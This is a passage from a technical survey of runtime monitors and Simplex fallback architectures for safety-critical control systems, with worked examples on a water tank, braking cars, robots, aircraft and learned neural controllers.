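The bound is also needed to judge what happened between past readings. Suppose the commanded flow is zero and two readings, two seconds apart, both show 0.5 litres. They fit the model, but without the bound, the tank could have overflowed and drained again in between. If δ is 0.05, the level cannot have risen above 0.55 litres. Mitsch and Platzer relate this to an earlier result about model checking, which says that a computer cannot use sampled values to approximate all reachable states within a fixed error unless there is a known limit on how fast the state can change.

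The deviation bound is itself an environment assumption, and the monitors can check it only in part. If the level rises by more than (f + δ)t over a cycle, the bound was false, but a brief surge and a brief leak can cancel out within a cycle and go undetected. The bound also has to be small enough for the fallback to work. If unexpected inflow could exceed 1 litre per second, draining at the full rate would not keep a full tank from overflowing.

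An engineer who cannot justify any bound can still use the model monitor. It detects deviations at the readings, and the fallback then takes over, but the fallback is not guaranteed to succeed.

### A simulated run

Mitsch and Platzer simulated the tank with m = 1 and ε = 2 seconds, using the model monitor and the controller monitor. The simulation contained two separate faults.

In the first three cycles, the controller asked for the same inflow each time. By t = 4 seconds the tank was too full for it. The controller monitor rejected the command, and the fallback drained the tank instead. (The article gives the inflow as 5/2, which must be a misprint, since the rule never allows more than 1/2 in this tank.)

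Normal operation then resumed until t = 12, when the level began to rise at f + 1/20 instead of f. At t = 14, the model monitor detected that the tank contained 0.1 litres more than the model predicted, and the fallback drained the tank, which had not overflowed.

The controller monitor could not have detected this disturbance. At t = 12 the command obeyed the rule, and at t = 14 the monitor would have used the new level to calculate a lower limit for f, without any record of what the level should have been. The model monitor on its own would not have stopped the bad command at t = 4, because it would have reported the problem one cycle later.

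The tank did not overflow during the disturbance because the extra inflow was small and there was enough free space. If the level had been at 0.95 litres with no commanded flow, the same disturbance would have caused an overflow after one second, before the alarm. A prediction monitor with δ = 1/20 would have kept enough space free.

### Monitor sizes and synthesis times

Mitsch and Platzer also derived monitors for vehicle models from earlier studies. The table shows controller monitors that the theorem prover KeYmaera X produced automatically on a 2.4 GHz laptop-class processor. An operation is one arithmetic, comparison or logical operator in the formula.

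| System | Steps in the safety proof | Operations in the monitor | Time to derive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 12 | 0.3 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 969 | 78 | 3.3 s |
| Speed-limit control on a motorway | 410 | 163 | 2.1 s |
| Ground robot avoiding obstacles | 3,350 | 108 | 23.4 s |

The derivation happens once, before deployment. At runtime, evaluation time grows linearly with the formula's length, so a control computer can easily evaluate formulas of this size.

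The results are less complete for the monitors that check the environment. The tank's model monitor has 58 operations, and its prediction monitor, the only one in the evaluation, has 43. For the vehicles, KeYmaera X could not yet handle all the necessary differential equations, and an older prover produced model monitors with 1,111 operations for cruise control and 19,850 for speed-limit control. These formulas repeated similar conditions many times and were too large for the team's software to simplify.

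In theory, automatic derivation always succeeds if the differential equations have solutions that the prover can use and the control cycle contains no inner loops. For prediction monitors, the deviation must also have a constant limit. The ground robot's equations do not meet the first condition, but its controller monitor does not need the equations.

### Tolerance and false alarms

The condition x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ requires an exact match. Real sensors and valves are never exact, so a monitor that checked this condition unchanged would raise an alarm in almost every cycle, and the fallback would keep the tank nearly empty.

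One solution is to include the expected inaccuracy in the model before proving it safe. In Mitsch and Platzer's extended tank, the measured level xₛ may be wrong by up to u, the real inflow may be up to d times the commanded one, and the controller's clock may run slow by a fraction of up to c. The rule for inflow becomes

f ≤ (m − xₛ − u)(1 − c)/(dε)

A monitor derived from this model raises an alarm only if no combination of errors within these limits explains the readings. Allowing for these errors also requires a stricter rule for the controller. If u = 0.05, d = 1.1 and c = 0.01, the highest allowed inflow at a reading of 0.8 litres falls from 0.1 to about 0.07 litres per second. Wider tolerances therefore reduce false alarms but slow the filling.

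The tolerance can also depend on the direction of the error. The extended model lets the tank drain arbitrarily fast, because a leak cannot make it overflow. The monitor therefore never reports a leak, which is acceptable if overflow is the only danger but not if somebody depends on the water.

### From formula to machine code

A ModelPlex formula uses real numbers, which computers can store only approximately. A rounding error could make the monitor pass a narrow violation, and a compiler could introduce further errors. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a chain of tools that turns a verified dL model into machine code for the monitors, with a proof for each step.

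VeriPhy replaces each real number with two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. A comparison is then true, false or unknown. If the bounds on a distance are 54 and 56 mm and the rule requires at least 55 mm, the result is unknown, and the program treats that as a failed check. A verified compiler for the programming language CakeML translates the program into machine code. The team also built a separate, verified proof checker that confirms the proofs from KeYmaera X, so that an error in that prover would be noticed.

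The main example is a robot that drives towards an obstacle at distance d. It may choose any speed up to a maximum V if d ≥ εV, and otherwise it must stop. In each cycle, the program gets a speed from an unverified controller, checks it against this rule, and substitutes zero if it fails. The program then sends the command to the motors, reads the sensors, and runs a plant monitor, which checks whether the environment is behaving acceptably.

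The plant monitor does not require the exact distance that the model predicts. It uses a weaker condition from the safety proof,

d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

which means that the robot has enough room to continue at speed v until its next decision is due. Suppose the robot drives at 25 cm/s from a distance of 75 cm, with ε = 0.22 seconds. After 0.2 seconds the model predicts 70 cm. A reading of 68 cm contradicts that prediction but easily passes the weaker check, which requires only 0.5 cm.

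The weaker check avoids many false alarms but can give very little warning. The model assumes the obstacle stays still. If the obstacle approaches at 25 cm/s when the robot is 6 cm away, they collide after 0.12 seconds, before the next reading. A monitor that compared exact distances would have raised an alarm while the obstacle was still far away, but it would also have raised one for every small sensor error.

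The two checks also lead to different responses. A bad command from the controller triggers a fallback that Bohrer and colleagues have proved safe. If the plant monitor's check fails, the verified program exits its control loop and returns control to ordinary user code, which may attempt an unverified recovery. The fallback's proof relies on the same plant model, so it does not guarantee safety once that model is wrong.

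### Tests on a robot

Bohrer and colleagues tested the program on a GoPiGo3, a small robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi computer. Its laser sensor measured distance to within 3 cm, and each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 cm/s. They tested one controller that stopped correctly and another that they had designed to accelerate to full speed near the obstacle.

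The monitor overrode the faulty controller just before its commands became unsafe. The team reports that the fallback took over at about 4.6 cm and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, and when the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it.

The team also simulated more hostile conditions, with larger sensor errors and an obstacle that moved maliciously. The plant monitor detected these violations. According to the article's text, the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but the caption of the corresponding graph describes collisions caused by the environment. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the monitors did not raise excessive false alarms, but they give no rate. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a summary of the project, also mentions tests in the vehicle simulator AirSim.

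The proof does not cover the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors, which the user has to write. Most of the bugs in the verified distributed systems described in the first section were in hand-written connecting code like this. The proof assumes that the sensor code returns the true distance. On the real robot, the distance could be off by 3 cm, so the team added a safety margin of about that size. The proof also assumes that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory.

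### Later work

Recent projects apply the same method to controllers that learn. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) prove that a rule for following another car on a motorway is safe, and derive a controller monitor from it. They describe three uses for the formula. A monitor can replace an unsafe command with the fallback's. A shield, which restricts the controller's options, can select the safe action that the neural network rates highest. Before deployment, a verification tool can search for any situation in which the network would break the rule.

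Prebet and colleagues had more trouble with the environment than with the rule. They used an existing driving simulator whose behaviour did not match its written specification. In the default configuration, a "brake" command lowers a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and accelerates. They trained a new network with direct control over the brakes, but when they analysed it, they still found unsafe behaviour, including 538 examples in the simulator's default traffic.

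They had also planned to apply the shield only while a model monitor confirmed that the simulator was following the dL model. In early experiments, the simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would have been inactive in most situations. They relaxed the monitor to check only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. This kept the shield in use but lost the model monitor's main advantage of early detection, because a plant can depart from the model for some time before the invariant fails.

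*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, a bound so cautious that the system can hardly move. In one example, a train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The controller can rely only on the weakest braking that the current limits on θ and φ allow. As the train measures its own acceleration, a statistical procedure narrows these limits. If the guaranteed braking rose from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s², the stopping distance at 20 m/s would fall from 400 to 250 m.

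An engineer proves the safety rule once, for all possible values of the limits, so no new proof is needed during the journey. Because the measurements are noisy, there is a small, controlled chance that a limit is wrong, so the guarantee is probabilistic. The method also keeps the tightest limit it has found so far. This is sound if θ and φ are constant, but if the brakes wear out, the method can use an old measurement to justify a stopping distance that the train no longer achieves.

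*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses dL to verify control envelopes, which are sets of permitted commands like the tank's rule for f. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a research agenda that includes automatic monitor generation for systems with neural components. Besides the formula, it says, a derivation has to settle which variables the monitor can observe, how much history it must keep, and how it represents uncertainty. In the tank, a single sensor reading is enough to settle most of these. For a car with a neural perception system, the distance to the obstacle is already the output of a network, and the monitor is only as reliable as that output.

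## Switching to a simpler safe controller

The fallback controllers in the previous section are part of a design called the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network or another program too complicated to verify, normally runs the plant. A simpler fallback controller has a safety proof. In every control cycle, a switching rule selects which controller's command goes to the plant. ModelPlex's controller and prediction monitors are switching rules of this kind.

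### Origin in software upgrades

Simplex began as a way to change control software without stopping a factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The software change was small, but the line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the original program had left, and the last attempt to modify that program had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

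Simplex allows its programs to give different outputs, as long as each keeps the plant within the same safety limits. The computers therefore monitor the plant's behavior instead of comparing outputs step by step. Taking a majority vote among three computers running the same software does not protect against bugs, because all three copies share them. Voting also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If an engineer upgrades only one computer, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect, but if the engineer upgrades two, the new version wins the vote even if it has a bug.

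In the team's demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members rewrote the control software while it ran and inserted whatever bugs they liked. The team reports that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a machine used in making semiconductors.

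Sha made the general argument in 2001 in a paper called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo's slides on that paper set out its model of reliability, in which a program of complexity C, developed with effort E, completes a mission without failing with probability

R = e^(−C/E)

in suitable units. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single program has a reliability of 90%. Three teams that share the same effort and let their programs vote reach only 83%, even if their bugs are independent, which is a generous assumption. A program with a tenth of the complexity reaches 98% with half the effort. Sha therefore recommended a simple core for the critical requirements, with the complex software on top of it. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's.

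Simplex addresses faults in the advanced controller, such as coding bugs, bad designs, and programs that hang or use too much processor time. Sha and colleagues run the advanced controller in its own area of memory and give the fallback a higher priority on the processor, so that a crash in one doesn't stop the other. They assume that the sensors reveal the plant's state and that the controllers can steer it. As in VeriPhy, the fallback's proof relies on the plant model.

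The idea also applies to vision systems, not only to steering and braking. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one and gaining the features of the other. Crenshaw used it to improve the vision system of a laboratory where model cars had been colliding. The new system also reported a confidence level for each car's location, so that a car could stop when its location was uncertain. In trials, it reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

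### The recoverable region

As with the water tank, a switching rule that waits for an unsafe state acts too late, so the fallback controller has to take over while it can still keep the system safe. The fallback's recoverable region is the set of states from which it is certain to do so.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the region precisely. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows s after one cycle of command a, let β(s) be the fallback's command in state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region R is the largest set for which

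s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R ∩ U = ∅

The first condition means that if the plant is in R, it will also be in R after one cycle of the fallback. The second means that every state in R is safe. So if the fallback takes over while the plant is in R, the plant stays safe as long as the fallback remains in control.

Switching at the edge of R would still be too late. The switching rule runs once per cycle, and a bad command can carry the plant across the edge before the rule runs again. The rule must therefore look one cycle ahead and leave the advanced controller in charge only if

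f(s, a) ∈ R for every command a that it could give

If this condition holds, the plant will still be in R at the next decision, whatever the advanced controller does. If it doesn't, the fallback takes over immediately, and the plant is still in R because the previous check guaranteed it. The only other requirement is that the plant starts in R.

The braking car's fallback brakes at 6 m/s², so its recoverable region contains every state in which the gap to the obstacle exceeds the braking distance, v²/2b. At 20 m/s that distance is 33.3 m. Suppose the advanced controller's worst command is to accelerate at 2 m/s². In one 0.1-second cycle the car would move 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s, and then need 34.0 m to stop. The rule therefore switches to the fallback when the gap falls to about 36.0 m.

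Suppose the gap is 36.5 m. The advanced controller keeps control and accelerates as hard as it can. One cycle later the gap is 34.5 m, which is too small for another cycle of full acceleration, so the fallback controller takes over and brakes. The car stops about half a metre from the obstacle.

The rule can be less strict if it takes into account the command the advanced controller has chosen. The table gives the gap each command requires at 20 m/s.

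| Command for the next cycle | Distance moved | Speed afterwards | Braking distance afterwards | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.01 m | 20.2 m/s | 34.0 m | 36.0 m |
| Hold the speed | 2.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 33.3 m | 35.3 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 1.99 m | 19.7 m/s | 32.3 m | 34.3 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 1.97 m | 19.4 m/s | 31.4 m | 33.3 m |

Phan and colleagues describe both approaches. An engineer can shrink R in advance by the greatest distance any command could move the plant in one cycle, or the computer can simulate the proposed command. If the plant's response is uncertain, the computer has to check every state that could follow, as ModelPlex's prediction monitor does.

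### Computing the region

The car needs only a formula for its braking distance. For most plants, engineers use either a Lyapunov function or reachability analysis.

A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy that always decreases while the fallback is in control. Suppose a robot must stay within 1 m of a line. Let x be its position to one side of the line in metres and v its sideways speed in m/s, and suppose the fallback accelerates it sideways at −x − v. The function

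V = 1.5x² + xv + v²

then falls at the rate x² + v², until the robot is back on the line. The states with V ≤ 1.25 form an ellipse that just touches x = 1 and x = −1. Since V never rises, a robot that starts inside the ellipse stays inside and never strays more than 1 m from the line. With more variables, software searches for the largest ellipsoid that fits within the safety limits.

The ellipse leaves out some states from which the fallback would succeed. A robot 0.8 m from the line and moving away at 0.5 m/s has V = 1.61, so the switching rule would treat it as unrecoverable, but the fallback would turn it around at 0.91 m.

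Reachability analysis calculates where the plant can go under the fallback. It starts with a set of states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and computes a set that contains every state the plant could reach from there in a short time. It then repeats the step from the new set. If the newest set lies entirely inside those already computed, the plant can never leave them while the fallback is in control. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, together they form a recoverable region.

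This method can follow irregular shapes, but it can also fail to recognise some safe states. The program has to enclose each set in a simple shape, which includes some states that the plant cannot reach, and the excess grows with every step. The analysis may then warn of a collision that cannot happen, or never find a set that lies inside the earlier ones. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) notes that many papers on Simplex avoid these difficulties by assuming that the fallback and the switching rule have already been verified. Their guarantees no longer hold if that assumption is wrong.

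Their own method starts with a cautious region and enlarges it during operation. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would leave the region, the fallback takes over, and the computer analyses the state the command would have led to. If it can prove that the fallback is safe from there, it adds that state and all the states that follow it to the region, and the switching rule permits the same command next time. If the proof fails, the computer looks for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region. The method therefore does most of its extra work early on, before the region covers the states the advanced controller usually visits.

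### Two tests around neural networks

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two Simplex systems, each built around a neural controller. In each system, one chip ran two isolated virtual machines, one containing the neural network and the other containing the fallback controller, the switching rule and the connection to the motors.

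The first system was a Furuta pendulum, a pole attached to the end of a rotating arm. The team trained a small network in simulation to keep the pole upright and used an ellipsoid as the recoverable region. The switching rule calculated an index that is 0 at balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. When somebody pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback brought it back, and the network resumed control.

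This system did not predict the state one cycle ahead. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, but they left it out because the slowest complete control cycle already took 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds. They also considered the ellipsoid much smaller than the true recoverable region. To check this, they ran simulations starting from points on its edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered every time. The omission caused no failure in their experiments, but the system has no proof of safety.

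The second system was a rover that drove along a 20-metre laboratory course with two turns. The team defined three zones by distance from the nearest obstacle instead of computing a recoverable region. The fallback limited the rover to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and it stopped the rover in the inner zone until a person allowed it to continue. The team chose these values by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor.

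When the rover approached a wall at about 3 m/s, its top speed, the zones stopped it before the wall. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the fallback ordered a stop within the 100-millisecond control cycle. In a simulated attack, the team doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover began to weave and entered the outer two zones several times, but it finished the course without an emergency stop. The team kept the side zones narrow because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about 2 m wide. The narrow zones were sufficient at the network's normal speed of up to 1 m/s.

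### Returning control and retraining

In early versions of Simplex, the advanced controller stayed off after a failure until a person switched it on again. That suits a faulty software upgrade, but a delivery robot that made one mistake couldn't finish its route until someone intervened. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex returns control automatically, and it retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, while the safe controller is running.

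They describe two rules for returning control to the network. The computer can simulate the network's next few commands and hand control back if none would trigger another switch, or it can wait until the plant is well away from the switching boundary. When their simulated rover is moving at full speed, the safe controller takes over if the next cycle would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which guarantees no further switch for several cycles.

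While the fallback controller drives the rover, the network keeps outputting commands, but they have no effect. The computer simulates what each command would have done and penalises those that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region.

The team ran this system from 10,000 random starting positions in a fixed field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 runs and was in control for 70,974 cycles, with one training update per cycle. The team then tested the original and retrained networks without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting positions.

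| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, presumably because they focused on situations where the network had gone wrong. The retrained network still made a dangerous mistake in 8 of 1,000 runs on a course it had already encountered, so it needs the fallback.

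Another test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a person with diabetes. An excessive dose can't be removed once delivered, so the fallback stops the pump. The recoverable region contains the states in which stopping the pump is enough to prevent dangerously low blood sugar. The team deliberately used a poorly trained network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested alone, the original network gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained network in none.

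A related experiment shows that a safety mechanism can interfere with learning. A network that learns only from corrected commands gets no signal that its own were bad. In the experiment, networks were trained to balance a pendulum in two ways. In the first, a safe command replaced every unrecoverable one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the second, the network learned from its own unrecoverable command, which carried a penalty. Safe commands then brought the run to an end, but the network did not learn from them. After a million training steps, the networks trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 tests, while the penalised networks gave none.

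### A fallback without a proof

Verifying a fallback controller beforehand can be as hard as verifying the advanced controller, for example when 15 aircraft have to avoid one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with a check during operation. The fallback can be any program that produces plans, and the system tests each plan before relying on it.

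The system always stores one plan that it has already found to be safe. Each control cycle then proceeds as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback produces a plan that begins with that command and then brings the plant to safety.
3. The decision module, the program that applies the switching rule, simulates the plan. If the plant's behaviour is uncertain, it calculates all the states that the plan could lead to.
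4. If the plan is safe permanently, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
5. The plant receives the first command of the stored plan.

Suppose the braking car is 37 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². A buggy fallback then plans to brake at only 5 m/s². After the first cycle, the car would be 35.0 m from the obstacle but would need 40.8 m to stop. The decision module therefore rejects the plan, and the car follows its stored plan, which already leads to a safe stop.

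Safety follows by induction. The system starts with a safe plan, a safe plan remains safe after its first command, and only another safe plan can replace it. The proof doesn't require either controller to be correct. A decision module that rejected every proposed plan would also keep the system safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the advanced controller stays in control. It does so throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

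In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The decision module rejected a plan 10 times, but all the robots arrived. They never came closer than 1.724 units to one another, and the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

In a harder simulation, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. The fallback used neural networks designed to prevent collisions between two aircraft, and the team applied them to larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Black-box Simplex, with a limit of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and took them much further off course. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while black-box Simplex kept a minimum distance of 1,500.5 feet.

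The drawback of this check is its computing time. The team's laptop simulated a single aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second control cycle, but crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. A slow check does not make the aircraft unsafe, because they follow the stored plan, but the advanced controller is then no longer in control. The check also relies on the same kind of plant model as an ordinary proof.

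### Several fallback controllers

A single fallback is often a compromise, because one that drives slowly may be able to recover from more situations, while a faster one returns control sooner. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) uses several fallbacks, each with its own recoverable region. The advanced controller keeps control as long as at least one fallback could take over. During a recovery, the system can also switch to a faster fallback once the robot is inside that fallback's region.

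The example is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement. Its ability to recover depends on how sharply the path bends. Before deployment, the team divided the possible curvatures into ranges and used reachability analysis to compute the region of recoverable states for each range. This took about 100 minutes per fallback. During operation, the robot estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the states that are recoverable throughout the relevant ranges. On a straight path, it doesn't have to allow for sharp bends, so it can leave the advanced controller in charge for longer.

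The team compared 24 settings of one path-following algorithm and chose a slow fallback, designed for 1 m/s, and a fast one, designed for 1.5 m/s. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, they reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. None of the 4,000 runs (four sets of 1,000) exceeded the 1 m limit. With both fallbacks available, the robot was on average 0.44 m from the path at the switch, a small gain over 0.41 m with the slow fallback alone and 0.39 m with the fast one alone.

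Looking one cycle ahead was enough in those simulations, but the real robot behaved differently because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. The team therefore repeated the test with longer predictions on circular tracks. The table gives the robot's largest distance from the path on any track.

| How far ahead the rule looked | Slow fallback | Fast fallback | Both |
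|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

With a 10-cycle prediction, either fallback alone kept the robot within the limit, but using both together did not. The violations occurred when the system went directly to the fast fallback. Only the 15-cycle prediction worked in every configuration. Jäger and colleagues found these values by trial, so the results on the real robot show a safety margin that worked in those tests but do not confirm the proof. The team suggests adding wheel slip and motor delays to the model so that a proof could determine the margin.

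They then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot around an urban test track with a 12-cycle prediction. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, and the fallbacks intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The decision module took 0.028 ms per cycle on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of the 50 ms available.

### The costs of switching

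A system that returns control to the advanced controller too early can switch back and forth between controllers, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the braking car's fallback takes over at 20 m/s with a gap of 35.9 m, and the advanced controller resumes as soon as the switching rule permits. After two cycles of full braking, the car travels at 18.8 m/s with a gap of 32.02 m. The rule requires 31.97 m at that speed, so the advanced controller resumes. If it then holds the speed for one cycle, the gap falls to 30.1 m and the fallback brakes again. The passengers feel a jolt each time, and the brakes wear faster. The pendulum's threshold of 0.1 and the rover's 0.81 m prevent this by requiring a clear margin before control returns, but they also keep the slower controller in control for longer.

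Safety filters and blending controllers avoid abrupt switches, but both have drawbacks. A safety filter changes the advanced controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the plant safe. This requires solving an optimisation problem in every cycle, and the problem may take too long to solve or have no solution. Jäger and colleagues note that the filter can also chatter near the edge of the safe region. A blending controller mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the fallback more weight as danger approaches. The mixture is harder to verify because two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands steers the vehicle into the tree.

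Simplex also loses performance whenever it switches unnecessarily. The switching rule has to use the region from which engineers can prove the fallback will recover, and as the robot at 0.8 m showed, that region can be considerably smaller than the actual recoverable region. Foo's slides include Sha's argument that the fallback should rarely restrict the advanced controller, because a simple controller built for stability can usually recover from more states than the advanced one uses. That may be true of the actual region, but it doesn't always hold for the provable one. Better analysis can enlarge the provable region and close some of the gap.

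Better analysis cannot remove the need for larger safety margins when designing for bad conditions. The car's 36.0 m threshold at 20 m/s assumes that it can brake at 6 m/s². On a slippery road, where it can brake at only 3 m/s², the same guarantee requires a threshold of 70.0 m. If the car cannot detect whether the road is slippery, it must use the 70.0 m threshold on dry roads too.

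## When the fallback depends on the assumption that failed

Suppose the braking car uses its dry-road threshold on a wet road. At 20 m/s, the fallback takes over 36 m from the obstacle and brakes as hard as it can. The road allows only 3 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², so the car reaches the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 3 × 36) = √184 ≈ 13.6 m/s

which is about 49 km/h. Every component worked as verified. The advanced controller gave only permitted commands, the switching rule acted at the right moment for its model, and the fallback applied full braking.

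Switching to a fallback protects a system against a bad controller, but not against a false environment assumption that the fallback's own proof needs. The proof usually needs it, because engineers verify the fallback and the switching rule against the same plant model and connect both to the same sensors. The recoverable region they compute is too large for the wet road, where a car 36 m from the obstacle can stop only if it is travelling below 14.7 m/s. A monitor that measures deceleration would detect the wet road only after braking has begun, when the car can no longer stop in time.

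### Bad commands and unexpected motion

In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove two theorems about what a fallback can repair. Both start from a state in which the safety proof's invariant is true.

The first theorem covers bad commands. The controller monitor rejects a bad command while it is still in the computer's memory, so the fallback's command can replace it. The invariant then holds in every state the plant model can reach during the cycle.

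The second theorem covers a plant that departs from the model. If the readings change from state μ to state ν and the model does not allow that change, the theorem establishes that the invariant would have stayed true if the fallback had acted from μ. But the monitor needs the reading at ν to detect the violation, and by then it is too late for the fallback to act from μ, because a plant such as a moving car cannot return to where it was a tenth of a second ago.

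Both theorems also require the plant to follow the model again once the fallback takes over, because they use the model's equations to describe what the plant does from then on. This may hold if the disturbance is brief. If the car crosses a patch of oil that halves its grip, its stopping distance grows by half the length of the patch. A fallback that takes over at 36 m has 2.7 m to spare, which is enough for a patch of about 5 m. On a road that is wet all the way, the car needs another 33.3 m to stop.

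The prediction monitor described earlier closes this gap with a bound on the deviation and enough spare room to absorb a deviation that large. Mitsch and Platzer build similar limits on actuator and sensor errors into the model, as they did for the extended water tank. The safety proof must then cover every error within those limits.

Allowing for the worst case within stated limits makes the system more cautious, as with the braking car, which uses its 70 m threshold on every road. It also makes the monitors larger. In a train-control example, the formula grew from 74 operators to 148 with actuator disturbance and 206 with sensor uncertainty. The limits are still assumptions, so a sensor that errs by more than its stated maximum invalidates the proof. Small errors can also accumulate, as a later section explains.

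### Compensating for physical damage

Damage to a machine can change the equations that describe it, just as rain changes the car's. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out in *RSimplex* that an ordinary Simplex design may then fail, because engineers computed its recoverable region for the undamaged machine. Their design adds a monitor for physical changes and a fallback that compensates for them.

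They write the plant's motion as

x′ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t)

where x is the state and u the command. The matrices A and B form the known model, and f stands for everything the model leaves out. In an intact machine f is small. If a pendulum's cart damages a wheel, friction rises and f grows.

The monitor estimates f by comparing the measured motion with the motion the model predicts for the command actually sent. A bug in the advanced controller therefore does not distort the estimate. The fallback takes over if the estimate is larger than an intact machine could produce, or if the plant is about to leave the recoverable region.

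The fallback then subtracts the estimated disturbance from its normal command. If damage pushes an aircraft's nose up, for example, the fallback moves the elevator to push it down by about the same amount. The cancellation is imperfect because the monitor smooths its estimate, but Wang and colleagues prove that the plant stays within a distance ε of the path an undisturbed plant would follow. They shrink the region used for switching by ε on every side, so the real path stays inside the original region.

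In simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion, a failure tripled the disturbance and made it oscillate 12 times faster. The monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of 5,000 runs. It missed a failure that made the disturbance oscillate at 150 Hz, because the smoothing removed most of the signal. Wang and colleagues argue that the other switching condition would still trigger once the aircraft reached the edge of the region, but the aircraft would take longer to settle.

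Another test combined software and physical failures. The advanced controller began issuing random commands after 0.25 seconds, and the fallback took over at 0.56 seconds, when the aircraft reached the edge of the region. The aircraft recovered despite two physical failures, at one and two seconds.

The guarantee requires a known upper limit on f for every failure, a minimum time between failures, and working sensors and actuators. The monitor and the switching rule must also be free of bugs. If engineers set a high limit on f to be safe, ε grows, and the region used for switching can shrink to nothing.

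Compensation also needs spare control power. A fallback could compensate for worn brake pads by pressing them harder, but on the wet road it already uses all the grip the tyres have, so pressing harder would only lock the wheels.

### Learning a new road

If the failed assumption is about grip, the fallback needs a different model for each surface. *SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020) stores several models, for example for dry, wet, snowy and icy roads. They differ mainly in a number k, which relates the friction torque on a wheel to its slip, the difference between the car's speed and the speed of the tyre's surface. The car's sensors identify the road surface, and the fallback loads the matching model. It controls speed while keeping slip below a limit for that surface, and it compensates for the remaining error much as RSimplex does.

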